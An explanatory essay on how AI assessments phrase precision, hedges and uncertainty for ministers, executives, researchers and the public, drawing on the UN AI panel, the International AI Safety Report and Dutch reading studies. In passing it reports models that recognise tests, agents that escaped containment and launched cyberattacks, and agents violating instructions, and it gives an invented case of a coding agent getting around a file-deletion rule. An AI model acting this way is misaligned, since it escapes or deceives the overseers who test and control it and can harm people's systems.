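# Writing one AI assessment for several audiences: effects on precision, hedging and uncertainty language

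## AI assessments and the people who read them

An AI assessment is a written evaluation of what artificial intelligence systems can do, what risks they pose, or how well companies and governments manage those risks. Scientific panels, specialist testers and the companies that build the systems all write them. Governments began commissioning international assessments after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. The same document often goes to ministers and their officials, company executives, researchers, and members of the public who want to know whether they can trust a chatbot.

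The writer of an AI assessment has to decide how precise to make each claim and how much uncertainty to express. The right choice depends on what the reader will do with the claim, which makes wording difficult when an assessment has several audiences. A range that suits a safety researcher may not help a minister, and the word "possible" on its own may mislead both.

### What the documents are

The *International AI Safety Report* is an international synthesis, which gathers and weighs other people's research. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in February. More than 100 experts contributed, and nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations commented on the drafts. The report covers only "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise with the most capable general-purpose systems, and makes no policy recommendations.

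In July 2026 a United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), published a *Preliminary Report* with a wider scope, including the economy, human rights, culture and children, though its mandate excludes military uses. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the February report, also co-chairs the panel. Its 40 members describe their text as a "broad consensus" and do not expect each member to endorse every point. Bengio and colleagues attach a similar disclaimer to the February report. The wording of a synthesis therefore has to be acceptable to a large group, which may explain why some of it seems oddly soft.

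Evaluators' measurement reports cover less ground in more depth. An evaluator runs one or more models through a set of tasks and publishes the scores and the method. Some evaluators are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and others are non-profits, such as METR, which measures how long a software task AI agents can complete. Their results look exact, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists several reasons to treat them with care. A model may have memorised the answers from its training data. Some tests have become too easy to separate a very capable model from a better one, and some models can distinguish a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues add the "evaluation gap", their term for the tendency of test scores to overstate how useful a system is in practice. In one study they cite, an AI agent wrote working code that people then spent considerable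 effort fixing, because its documentation, formatting and quality fell short of what a real project needs.

Developers also report on their own models, usually at release. They know things about the system that no outsider knows, and they have a stake in the results. The UN panel objects that companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mostly see whatever test data the developers choose to share. These reports still matter a great deal because release decisions rest on them.

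The documents draw on one another. A developer gives an evaluator access to a model, the evaluator publishes a score, a synthesis cites the score, and an official condenses the synthesis into a briefing. Each time someone rewrites the claim for a new reader, they may leave out the conditions under which it was true.

### The vocabulary of doubt

*Likelihood* is how probable people judge an event or a claim to be. Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did between 2018 and 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20 per cent. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record, gave 8 per cent.

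*Confidence*, unlike likelihood, describes the strength of the evidence and expert agreement behind a judgement. When the UN panel writes that scientists cannot yet say with confidence whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for a whole economy, it makes a statement about confidence and gives no likelihood. The two can vary independently. After ten thousand trials, a tester can be very sure that a model fails one time in ten, which is high confidence in a low likelihood. Someone else can estimate a fifty-fifty chance on almost no evidence. A reader who takes "we have low confidence that this will happen" to mean "this probably won't happen" has mistaken confidence for likelihood.

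*Precision* is how narrow a claim is, so "30 to 35 per cent" is more precise than "possible". Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can discover software vulnerabilities, and that an AI agent in one competition found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The second claim is far more precise, but it covers only one competition. Precision doesn't show whether a result is correct or would hold in other settings.

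A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens or limits a claim. Bengio and colleagues write that material generated by AI can change people's beliefs as effectively as material written by humans "in experimental settings". "In experimental settings" limits the claim to the conditions in which the effect was measured, and "can" means that the effect sometimes occurs, without specifying how often. Without these two hedges, the claim would also apply outside experiments, including to elections.

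A *caveat* is a stated limit on what a result shows. Bengio and colleagues report that on one benchmark of AI research engineering, agents beat humans at two-hour tasks but had lower success rates at eight-hour ones. Their caveat is that the benchmark leaves out real bottlenecks, such as ambiguous goals and the long wait to learn whether an improvement worked. A caveat usually has its own sentence, so an editor short of space can cut it without making the remaining text ungrammatical. Hedges are a little harder to cut because they are inside the claim.

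### Who reads, and to decide what

In *Uncertainty Communication*, a guide for the Dutch environmental assessment agency, Utrecht University researchers Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Wardekker (2007) ask writers to separate a report's intended readers, its primary audience, from everyone else with an interest in the subject. The primary audience for the large AI syntheses is clear enough. Bengio and colleagues want to help policymakers. But in a foreword to their report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw also names researchers, industry and civil society as users, and the United Nations announced its panel's assessments as a service to "policymakers and the public". With a readership that wide, the decisions people face are a better guide to what they need than their job titles.

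For members of the public the decisions are small, personal and frequent: whether to believe a chatbot about a rash, whether to let a child talk to an AI companion, and occasionally how to vote. According to the UN panel, one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness. Its passage on chatbots and mental health notes that studies have documented harmful responses in 9 per cent of interactions. Someone thinking of confiding in a chatbot needs to know what sort of conversations the 9 per cent came from, what "harmful" covered, and what to do instead, and has no use for a decimal place on the figure. The summary of PBL's *Guide for Uncertainty Communication* (2013), from the Dutch agency that took over the earlier one's work, observes that the general public does not always seem to need very detailed information. That sounds right for technical detail, but the public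 may need more context than specialists, who can supply it from memory.

Policymakers decide whether to legislate, spend money, or wait. Bengio and colleagues describe their position as an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Policymakers need an assessment to cover the size and likelihood of the harm, what a measure would change, and how soon better evidence might come. Kloprogge and colleagues point out that these needs change as an issue develops. While a government is still defining the problem, officials want to know what the effects might be and how large. Later they ask about causes, and once a policy is running they ask whether it is meeting its targets. Wardekker, van der Sluijs and colleagues (2008), in *Uncertainty communication in environmental assessments*, later surveyed people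 working in Dutch science and policy. Respondents thought it important to hear about uncertainty, as long as the account was concise and relevant to policy. Policymakers in a small earlier enquiry worried that too much stress on uncertainty would cause needless arguments.

An executive at a firm that uses AI decides whether to put a system to work on a particular task. One at a firm that builds AI decides whether to release a model, and with what safeguards. Both need to know how the system performs on work like theirs and how serious an error would be. For these readers, the qualifying words can matter more than the headline number. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which software developers believed that AI was making them faster, while it slowed experienced programmers by 19 per cent on complex coding tasks. The words "experienced" and "complex" are useful to someone about to buy licences.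 The date is useful too, because the study is from 2025 at the latest and companies have since replaced their tools.

Researchers use an assessment to decide whether to believe a result, try to repeat it, or work on something else. For that they need the model version, the prompts, the number of runs and the steps the testers took to keep answers out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues note that performance depends heavily on the particular test examples and prompt, which makes it hard to prove that a system *cannot* do something dangerous. Researchers want all of this information, including doubts with no bearing on any policy, but other readers don't, at least in the main text.

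One person may hold several of these roles. A member of parliament with a teenage daughter, for example, reads the chapter on AI companions as both a legislator and a parent.

### How much precision a decision needs

A more precise finding is not always better, and a vague one can still serve some readers. The cost-loss rule, from weather forecasting, is a simple way to check whether precision helps a particular reader.

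Suppose that acting costs a reader an amount C, and that it spares them a loss L which would otherwise strike with probability p. A reader who does nothing expects to lose p × L on average. A reader who acts pays C for certain. Acting is the cheaper course whenever C is smaller than p × L, or, dividing both sides by L, whenever

p > C / L

The reader's threshold is C / L, where L is the loss that the action prevents. If a safeguard stops only half of the damage, L is half as large and the threshold doubles.

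In an invented example, an assessment finds that a certain kind of company network has a 20 to 40 per cent chance of suffering an AI-assisted break-in within a year. Three firms each stand to lose £20 million, and each can prevent the loss, but their networks and prevention costs differ.

| Cost of acting | Loss avoided | Threshold | What "20 to 40 per cent" tells the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | £20 million | 5 per cent | Act: even 20 per cent is well above the threshold |
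| £6 million | £20 million | 30 per cent | Nothing yet: the threshold lies inside the range |
| £12 million | £20 million | 60 per cent | Do not act: even 40 per cent is below the threshold |

The firms at 5 and 60 per cent can already decide, and another year of research that narrowed the range would not change their decisions. More precision could help only the firm at 30 per cent, and even a perfect figure would be worth at most £2 million to it. If the true probability is 20 per cent, the expected loss is £4 million and the firm wastes £2 million by acting. If it is 40 per cent, the expected loss is £8 million and the firm wastes £2 million by not acting. A range of 22 to 28 per cent would settle the firm's decision, but an equally wide range of 27 to 33 per cent would not, because it includes values on both sides of 30 per cent.

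If the writer had put "possible" instead of the range, all three firms would be stuck, because the first could not rule out 2 per cent and the third could not rule out 70. This is a reason to give a range, even a wide one. The argument for narrowing the range is separate.

The same reasoning helps when forecasters disagree. The gap between the experts' 20 per cent and the superforecasters' 8 per cent is a serious scientific dispute, but it affects the decision to prepare only for readers whose thresholds lie between those figures. A government that would prepare at 5 per cent should prepare whichever group is right, and one that would prepare only at 50 per cent should not prepare in either case.

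At the extreme, a reader may need no number at all. In 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. "Could not exclude" is about as imprecise as a finding gets. But a safeguard is cheap next to a pandemic, so the threshold is tiny, and on the cost-loss rule a finding that weak can be enough. (Whether the companies reasoned this way is another question.)

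The rule has several limits. It treats the choice as a single yes or no, although most policymakers can also wait, and waiting has its own risks when the technology moves faster than the evidence. It requires the reader to assign numbers to both sides, which a legislator weighing children's safety against free expression cannot do. It also relies on averages, which suits an insurer better than someone whom one bad outcome would ruin. Finally, a writer rarely knows the readers' thresholds, and among thousands of readers, someone's will fall inside any range, so the rule cannot establish that a finding is precise enough for everyone. Writers can still use the rule to ask their primary audience, before the work starts, what they would do at the bottom of the range that they would not do at the top. If the answer is "nothing", the effort would be more useful elsewhere.

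### How much of it they read

All of this assumes that readers reach the sentence in question. The best evidence on whether they do comes from the Netherlands, where researchers in the 1990s observed politicians as they read.

Dutch members of parliament had good reason to read selectively. *Strategisch schrijven, doelgericht lezen* (1993), an article on how civil servants write policy papers and how politicians read them, reports that members received 48,148 pages of government post in 1991 and another 40,000 pages of other mail, or about 240 pages a day, including weekends. One committee chair in the study read four pages of a 104-page paper. His job at the meeting was to keep colleagues from straying into matters the paper did not cover, and for that he needed only its main points.

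According to Kloprogge and colleagues, the Dutch researcher Rob Neutelings found that members of parliament read on average a quarter of a policy text. A Dutch magazine piece on the research, *Niet grondig, wel efficiënt* ("not thorough, but efficient"), gives the figure as less than a quarter. *Reading to assess in professional life* (2001), a chapter on the reading styles of Dutch parliamentarians, describes 20 sessions in which they read policy documents while thinking aloud. The average most likely comes from these sessions or similar ones, so the sample was probably small. Twenty sessions are rather few for a precise average, though they are enough to show that people skip parts of a text.

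Individual readers vary widely around the average. *Niet grondig, wel efficiënt* follows three members through the same paper on benefit fraud. They read 17, 30 and 64 per cent of it, and they read different passages. The member who read 64 per cent had entered parliament only a few months before and wanted the history of the policy. Another was looking for one type of fraud, in which people register children who do not exist and collect child benefit for them. Her two colleagues skipped that subject. *Strategisch schrijven, doelgericht lezen* describes two members who read differently even though they were preparing for the same meeting with the minister about the same cycling plan. One went straight to page 11 and skimmed the headings, first lines and tables of the rest in about 20 minutes. The other read every word from the beginning and had finished nine pages after an hour. She distrusted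 the authors because she believed they hid the difficult points on purpose.

Annemarie Vaessen found a lower figure, with policymakers reading 9 per cent of policy reports. Kloprogge and colleagues, who cite her study as forthcoming, think this is closer to real life, and with good reason. Neutelings let his readers choose the document, whereas Vaessen's had to read something their work required, in limited time and with phone calls and other interruptions included. Kloprogge and colleagues give no sample size, though, so 9 per cent is better treated as an order of magnitude than as a measurement. It is consistent with the Dutch agency PBL's advice to its own staff. The *Gedetailleerde leidraad*, PBL's detailed guidance on uncertainty, warns that policymakers typically have time for one A4 sheet.

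Which 9 per cent matters more than the figure itself. Vaessen and her colleague Elling divided reports into a primary layer, made up of the summary, introduction, conclusions and whichever chapters answer the reader's own question, and a background layer, which is everything else. Policymakers, members of parliament and campaigners all spent significantly more time on the primary layer, and they used the summary, the introduction and the table of contents to decide what else to open. Writers, meanwhile, put most of their information about uncertainty in the background layer. Vaessen concluded that readers often miss the very information they need to judge how strong the conclusions are. (The remedy that Kloprogge and colleagues propose is progressive disclosure, which means giving more detail on uncertainty with each deeper layer.)

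Readers' own opinions also affect what they read. Vaessen and Elling found that people who liked a report's conclusion read more of it, but Vaessen argues that they may hurry past the doubts, since doubts weaken a conclusion they welcome. People who disliked the conclusion either gave up early or looked for uncertainties to use against it. If this pattern holds for AI assessments, a caveat deep in the text will mostly be read by people who want to discredit the rest.

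Layout also gives writers some influence over what readers skip. In *Grafische en inhoudelijke structuuraanduiders in adviesrapporten*, Lagerwerf, Cornelis and colleagues gave six versions of one advisory report, each with different signposts to its structure, to 160 professionals who had little time. The readers read selectively, and how they selected varied with the version.

These are Dutch studies, mostly of politicians and officials, and none of the participants was reading about AI. Executives, and members of the public reading at home, may behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report* runs to about 150 pages before its references. If the figures carry over even roughly, someone who reads a quarter of it will read under 40 pages, and someone who reads 9 per cent will read 13 or 14. The list of key developments, the executive summary and the introduction take up six of those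 13 or 14, which leaves seven or eight for everything else. In the section on current capabilities, the passage on evidence gaps comes last.

The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is shorter, with 46 pages before the references, so 9 per cent is about four pages. Its three-page executive summary warns, among other things, that AI may allow novices to do harm with biotechnology. The "may" is appropriate, but the fuller statement, that the actual extent of the risk from engineered pathogens remains poorly understood, comes on page 45, in a list of areas where the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The UN's web page for the report offers the executive summary in six languages but the full text only in English and French. A delegate who reads only Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish can therefore read the warning there but not the fuller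 statement.

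## How a text written for everyone changes what it says

Selective reading is one reason people miss a caveat. Sometimes, though, the authors left out the sentence a reader needed because they knew that other people would also read the document. They may have softened a warning that customers would see, or settled for the only wording that all their co-authors could accept.

### Credibility in front of two audiences

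*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models one informed person addressing two listeners with different interests. Economists use "cheap talk" for claims that take no money or effort to make, bind nobody and can't be checked. Much of what a developer publishes about a new AI model comes close to this, since outsiders usually can't rerun the tests.

In the model, a sender knows which of two states the world is in. Each of two receivers chooses between two actions and does best when her action fits the state. Neither receiver cares what the other does, but the sender's payoff is the sum of two parts, one for each receiver. Farrell and Gibbons set each part to zero when that receiver takes the wrong action for the state, so the remaining numbers measure what the sender gains or loses when a receiver acts on the truth.

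Suppose the sender is a developer whose tests have revealed either a high or a low risk of misuse. Let v be what the developer gains when the regulator acts on the truth, and w what it gains when customers do, with a subscript for the state. Readers can believe the developer only if it has no reason to lie in either state, so its word is credible

- to the regulator in private, if v_high ≥ 0 and v_low ≥ 0
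- to customers in private, if w_high ≥ 0 and w_low ≥ 0
- in public, if v_high + w_high ≥ 0 and v_low + w_low ≥ 0

The developer gains 1 when the regulator correctly believes that the risk is high, perhaps because the regulator can help to prevent a disaster that people would blame on the company. It also gains 1 when the regulator correctly believes that the risk is low, because the regulator then leaves it alone. A private report to the regulator is therefore credible in both states. But customers leave when they learn that the risk is high, so the developer loses 2, and they buy when they learn that it is low, so the developer gains 2.

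Now the developer has to publish. In the high-risk state, telling the truth gives it a payoff of 1 − 2 = −1, while falsely saying "low risk" gives it 0 because both readers then act on a mistake. So it would lie. In the low-risk state, telling the truth gives it 1 + 2 = 3, so it would say "low risk" then too. Readers know they would see "low risk" in either state, so they learn nothing from it. As a result, the public gets no warning when risk is high, and an honest developer with a safe model cannot credibly say that it is safe.

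If losing customers costs the developer only 0.5 and winning them brings in 0.5, the sums are 0.5 in the high-risk state and 1.5 in the low-risk state. Both are positive, so the public statement is credible, and customers learn the true risk, which the developer would have hidden from them in private.

Farrell and Gibbons distinguish five cases. The payoffs in the table are invented to fit them, with the high-risk figure first in each pair.

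| Case | Regulator acts on the truth | Customers act on the truth | Sum | Where the developer's word is credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | To each in private, and in public |
| One-sided discipline | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1.5 | To the regulator in private, and in public |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −2, 2 | −1, 3 | To the regulator in private only |
| Mutual discipline | 2, −1 | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | In public only |
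| No communication | −1, 1 | −2, 2 | −3, 3 | Nowhere |

In mutual discipline, a developer always wants the regulator to think the risk is high, perhaps to win public money for safety research, and always wants customers to think it is low. Neither audience should believe what the developer says in private. When it addresses both in public, the two incentives, with these numbers, cancel out.

Farrell and Gibbons's model has only two states, but they note that with three, a sender may be able to reveal one state in public while lumping the other two together. A developer that cannot credibly distinguish "moderate" from "high" in a published report might still credibly write "not low". On this account, a vague public sentence can be the most precise claim that an author with a stake in the outcome can credibly make. With two states, a sender who is credible to each receiver alone is always credible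 to both together. McLean's master's thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (2008), found that with three states there are cases in which information flows in private but no public message is credible.

People behave roughly as the theory predicts, at least for small stakes. Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, had 48 Princeton students play for money. A sender saw whether the state was heads or tails and sent a message to one or two receivers, who then chose an action. The experimenters compared each two-receiver game with the two one-receiver games that made it up. Senders' truthfulness rose, fell or stayed the same as predicted in all ten comparisons, and receivers adjusted their trust as predicted in eight. Receivers paid most attention to their own relationship with the sender and partly ignored the other receiver, though they improved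 with practice. Someone who reads a single AI assessment gets no such practice, so a customer may well take a developer's report at face value without wondering what the company would have written for regulators alone.

The model leaves out reputation and the law, both of which discourage lying, and it doesn't apply once an independent evaluator can check the claim. It fits developers' reports on their own AI systems much better than a synthesis by academics.

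### Forty authors and one text

An expert panel's text changes because its members have to agree on it, even though most of them have nothing to sell to the reader.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had little time, because its members took up their posts in February 2026 and had to publish by the start of July. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair, described the process to the General Assembly on 19 June (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The panel split into seven working groups by theme, and any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. Each group had a volunteer facilitator who kept it on schedule but had no extra say over the content. After a meeting in Madrid in April, the panel added a smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to handle urgent decisions. The other co-chair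 said the writing itself took about a month and a half.

That co-chair is Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. She told reporters on 1 July that the panel had built the report to work "at two levels at once", for governments, its primary audience, and for the public. According to the United Nations transcript, she also called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and "the minimum we all agree on". Software produced the transcript, and the one from June has her saying that 33 countries were represented, while the list of members shows 37. But the phrases about two levels and the floor appear in both transcripts, so they are very probably her words.

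It is less certain that "floor" is accurate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI claims a "broad consensus", not unanimity. Ressa's own explanation was that forty scientists who must agree "build toward the center", which suggests a position near the middle of the group's opinion rather than at its minimum.

Suppose ten panel members are discussing a danger. Three would sign nothing stronger than "may happen", four would go as far as "is likely", and three would sign "is almost certain". If every member has a veto, the panel writes "may happen", and the sentence is a floor in Ressa's sense. If a broad majority is enough, the panel may write "is likely", which puts three members' names on a sentence stronger than they believe. Readers can't tell from the published wording which rule the panel used. Even under a veto, "may happen" is a strange floor, because someone who thinks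 the danger very unlikely can sign it too.

The co-chairs used stronger words when they spoke for themselves. In a United Nations press release on launch day, Ressa called the risks "to our species" too high, a judgement that the panel's executive summary does not make. *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, a news item from the Nigerian press-freedom organisation Media Rights Agenda, quotes a joint message published beside the report, in which the co-chairs wrote that the AI race is leading the world into risks "whose magnitude is grossly underestimated". Since the evidence was the same, the obvious explanation for the difference in tone is that forty people had to agree on the report, although press releases tend to use strong language whoever writes them.

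Later comparisons are harder to interpret. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, on 23 September, Bengio described uncontrolled AI as an "unprecedented threat". By then he could point to agents from leading companies that had escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks, so some of the difference reflects new events. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports that, at a meeting during the same General Assembly, he called it "almost certain" that some AIs would become smart enough to get through people's defences. This is compatible with the panel's "may", because he was describing what would happen if capabilities keep advancing and nobody solves alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Individuals also don't always hedge less than committees. In July, Bengio told reporters that he was agnostic about how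 soon AI might start to speed up its own development.

Agreement also affects what goes into a report. The panel makes no recommendations, and reporters from Al Jazeera and AFP pressed the co-chairs on this at the launch. One asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that facts and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the facts. He cited the political wrangling over summaries at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Ressa said that leaving policy out makes the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

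Neutral wording can leave out facts as well as preferences. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the report's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" because it leaves out the people who design and train them. He contrasts this with a bullet point deep in the same report that identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. His criticism of the definition is fair, but it goes too far as a verdict on the whole report, since the executive summary describes at some length how few firms and countries control the technology. Still, many readers will see the definition early and never reach the bullet point.

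### Wording that is safe for every reader

Writers also have to consider how people who want to exaggerate or dismiss a shared text will quote it, so they tend to hedge. Hedging can make a sentence true but useful to few readers.

In its executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that the gap between AI capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A minister can use this to justify putting AI on the agenda, or to answer a colleague who calls the subject science fiction, but not to decide how much to spend. The cost-loss rule needs a probability and a loss, and the sentence gives neither. "May" could mean one chance in a million or nine in ten, and "catastrophic" could mean a failed power grid or the end of civilisation. The sentence also gives no date. The next sentence gives examples of how novices might misuse AI, but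 the first is fraud, which is a serious crime but not usually a catastrophe.

An executive deciding whether to deploy a customer-service agent learns nothing about that agent from a vague statement about AI risk written for everyone. A researcher finds no claim in it to test. Members of the public will tend to supply their own probability for a word like "may", as readers do with most uncertainty words, and people who already fear AI will probably supply a higher one than people who don't.

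The same paragraph contains a more useful sentence. The panel writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions, and that evidence of actual violations is accumulating. This sentence gives no number either, but several kinds of reader can act on it. An executive can require human approval before an agent deletes files or makes payments. A regulator can ask a company how it would detect a violation and what it would do next. Someone at home can decide not to give an agent their bank details. Researchers will still want to know how often violations occur and under what conditions, and a sceptic will point out that nobody has scientific guarantees about most software. But the sentence concerns something people can observe now, and it specifies what is missing. It shows that a panel can agree on a warning without weakening it to "may".

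The third example comes from the executive summary of the *International AI Safety Report*, in which Bengio and colleagues judge that AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate. Taken literally, this excludes almost nothing, because progress in any technology must do one of the three. The only information is in the word "plausibly", which implies that they considered each possibility and could not dismiss any of them.

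That is of some use to a government. Bengio told reporters at the UN briefing that decision-makers need choices that hold up whichever scenario occurs, and a finance ministry that had planned only for slow progress could take the sentence as a reason to prepare for fast progress too. The ministry could not use it to decide how much of the budget to move. The sentence gives little help to a school planning next year's computing course, or to a company deciding whether to train staff or wait for better tools. Researchers learn that experts disagree but not how their opinions are distributed, although Bengio and colleagues give the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates for very fast progress elsewhere in the report. A summary that included those two figures would still have been honest about the uncertainty, and readers who would act only above a certain probability could have used it.

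Ressa said that careful, hedged warnings are "quiet by nature" and lose out to louder ones in the present media system. This suggests that authors who choose the safest wording may overlook the risk that someone else will restate it more strongly, and that most people will hear the stronger version. At the July launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" when he introduced a report that made no recommendations.

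### The case for a single text

Despite these costs, a single public text has an advantage that tailored briefings lack, because it gives everyone the same account. In the game, customers learn about the high risk only because the developer has to address them and the regulator together. Similarly, every delegation at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July had access to the panel's report and knew that the others did too, so none could later claim to have received a milder account. Guterres made this point at the launch, saying that "we can no longer say we did not know".

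Vague wording can be useful. In *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984), the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg disputed the assumption that clearer communication is always better. He argued that an organisation can unite people around an abstract statement that each of them interprets differently, which he called "unified diversity". Ambiguity also makes it easier to change course later, because nobody has to retract anything. He noted that it can favour people who already have influence, since audiences that trust a speaker interpret vague statements charitably. His article is a theoretical essay, so it explains how ambiguity could hold a coalition together but not how often it does.

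The "evidence dilemma", which the UN panel also describes, is a likely example of this ambiguity. A delegate who wants rules now can quote the danger of acting too late, and one who prefers to wait can quote the need for evidence. Both can support the report and continue their talks the next year.

Farrell and Gibbons give an example of why an author might prefer vagueness to clarity, even when readers would have believed a clear statement. A boss knows which of two employees will be promoted and wants to keep both. Suppose an employee loses 3 by leaving if she would have been promoted, and loses 1 by staying if she would not. She stays if 3p > 1 − p, where p is her chance of promotion, that is, if p is above a quarter. While the boss says nothing, each employee puts her chance at a half, and both stay. Once he names the winner, the other leaves. His silence keeps both employees but harms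 the one who would have been better off knowing. A panel that uses vague language to keep every government involved should ask which of those governments is in her position.

Climate science is a long-running example of both the benefit and the cost. Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in average global temperature if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. In 1979 a panel of American scientists under Jule Charney put it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The IPCC repeated that range in its assessments of the 1990s, although the science had changed a great deal since 1979. In 1990 the available models gave results from 1.9 to 5.2 °C, but the IPCC judged that this did not justify changing the accepted range.

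In *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998), Jeroen van der Sluijs, Josée van Eijndhoven and colleagues argued that scientists had kept the numbers fixed by adapting what the numbers meant. Climate modellers, policy analysts and negotiators could all use the same range while understanding it in somewhat different ways, which helped to hold these groups together. They called the range an anchoring device. This is close to what Eisenberg described, except that the ambiguous statement was a pair of numbers, which most people would not think of as vague.

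Keeping the same range let governments negotiate for years without reopening the underlying physics at every meeting. But the early assessments did not state a probability for the range, and without one nobody could use it in calculations. An engineer designing a sea wall could not tell whether 4.5 °C was close to the worst case or just the edge of what scientists thought most likely. Someone comparing two editions might wrongly take the unchanged figures as confirmation, or as proof that researchers had learned nothing.

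The range for climate sensitivity may have stayed the same for so long partly because the uncertainty really was hard to reduce. The IPCC raised the lower end from 1.5 to 2 °C in 2007 and put it back in 2013. It narrowed the range substantially only in 2021, to between 2.5 and 4 °C, with a stated likelihood of at least two in three. So the old numbers may have been reasonable all along, but their meaning changed while the numbers stayed the same, and a reader outside the field had no way to notice.

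AI assessments will not have four decades to resolve this. The UN panel's figures ran to May 2026, and when Ressa presented them on 1 July, she said May already felt like a while ago. The panel's first full report is due in 2027. If it still includes the phrase "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", readers will need to know whether the panel still holds the same view or has only kept the wording.

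## Choosing between one text, layered versions and separate documents

A single public text gives every reader the same account at the same length, whether they are a minister or a test engineer. A layered report keeps the common account but presents it at several depths, with the same findings in each, so readers who want more detail can move from the summary to a chapter and then to an annex. Writers whose readers have little in common can instead produce separate documents, each with its own selection of findings.

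An example from PBL helps to show whether a readership needs one text, layered versions or a separate document. A study estimates emissions for a particular year and puts the chance of meeting the policy target at 50 per cent. Scientists will ask how the researchers worked this out, policymakers will ask what it means for their options, and citizens will ask whether it is good or bad and whether their health is at risk. An annex can answer the scientists, because they want more detail about the same finding. More detail about the emissions model would not tell citizens whether their health is at risk, so they need a separate document, or at least a sentence in the summary that addresses their question.

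### Progressive disclosure

Kloprogge and colleagues recommend progressive disclosure, the most developed method for layered reports. They adapted it from the design of computer decision tools for use in environmental reports. The outermost layer is a press release, or even one line on the eight o'clock television news. The summary comes next, then the chapters, and the innermost layer may be a footnote in the technical appendix of a background report.

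The outer layers contain less information about uncertainty, and of a different kind. In a summary, the writer can build the uncertainty into the wording of a finding and should concentrate on what it means for the decision. In an annex, the writer describes each uncertainty separately, with its type, size and source, whether or not it affects any policy. Kloprogge and colleagues give "may" and "might" as examples of uncertainty built into the wording. But they also advise writers to explain the implications of the doubt in the outer layers, and a reader can learn from "may" alone only that doubt exists.

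Before drafting, the writing team lists the main uncertainties, including those that come from its own assumptions and choice of method, and notes which ones further research could reduce. It then picks out the uncertainties that matter for policy. According to a checklist by Kloprogge and colleagues, an uncertainty is more likely to matter if the result lies close to a target or legal limit, if an error in one direction would have very different consequences from an error in the other, if catastrophic harm is possible, or if the assessors made a value-laden choice that some of the people affected would dispute. Next, the team agrees on its main messages, separates the well-founded ones from the speculative ones, and decides whether any result is too preliminary to communicate.

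Only then does the team fill in a planning table, with a row for each layer and twelve columns. The first three columns record the layer, its intended readers and the space available, in sentences, paragraphs or pages. Two more hold the background a reader needs and the main messages. The other seven concern uncertainty:

- statistical uncertainty, uncertainty about future scenarios, and plain ignorance
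- weaknesses in the evidence
- value-laden choices
- implications
- whether anyone can reduce the uncertainty
- how the team dealt with it
- any general explanation of uncertainty that the readers need

The cells contain key words, not finished text. Many cells in the press-release row will stay empty, which is fine as long as the omission is deliberate.

An invented example shows how this works for an AI assessment. An evaluator tests whether a coding agent gets around a rule against deleting files, and it does so in 3 of 200 runs, or 1.5 per cent. The developer has promised to release the agent without human supervision only if the rate is below 2 per cent. Because 200 runs are so few, the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, is about 0.3 to 4.3 per cent. A shortened planning table might look like this:

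| Layer | Readers and space | Main message | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | Journalists and the public, two sentences | The agent broke the rule in 3 of 200 tests | Too few tests to tell whether it meets the developer's limit |
| Summary | Executives and regulators, one paragraph | The measured rate is below the limit, but the true rate may not be | The true rate could be above 4 per cent, and settling the question would probably take more than 2,000 runs |
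| Chapter | Officials' advisers, two pages | When the agent broke the rule, and what it deleted | The full interval, and whether the agent recognised that it was in a test |
| Annex | Researchers, as long as necessary | Model version, prompts and a record of every run | How the evaluator calculated the interval, and whether the runs were independent |

The confidence interval first appears in the chapter, but every row above it includes the consequence the release decision depends on, which is that nobody yet knows whether the agent meets the limit.

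Suppose the press release and summary had said only that the agent scored 1.5 per cent, below its 2 per cent limit, and the interval had appeared in a footnote to the annex. Every sentence would have been true, but Kloprogge and colleagues warn against doing this. They write that such footnotes, once found and exposed, have often become "the dynamite" that destroyed the credibility of a risk assessment. They don't name a case at that point, but the claim is plausible, because even a public footnote will look like a secret to anyone who read only the summary. Elsewhere, their guide reproduces a UK Department of Health list of things that make a health risk more likely to become a major news story, and "alleged secrets" come second, after questions of blame.

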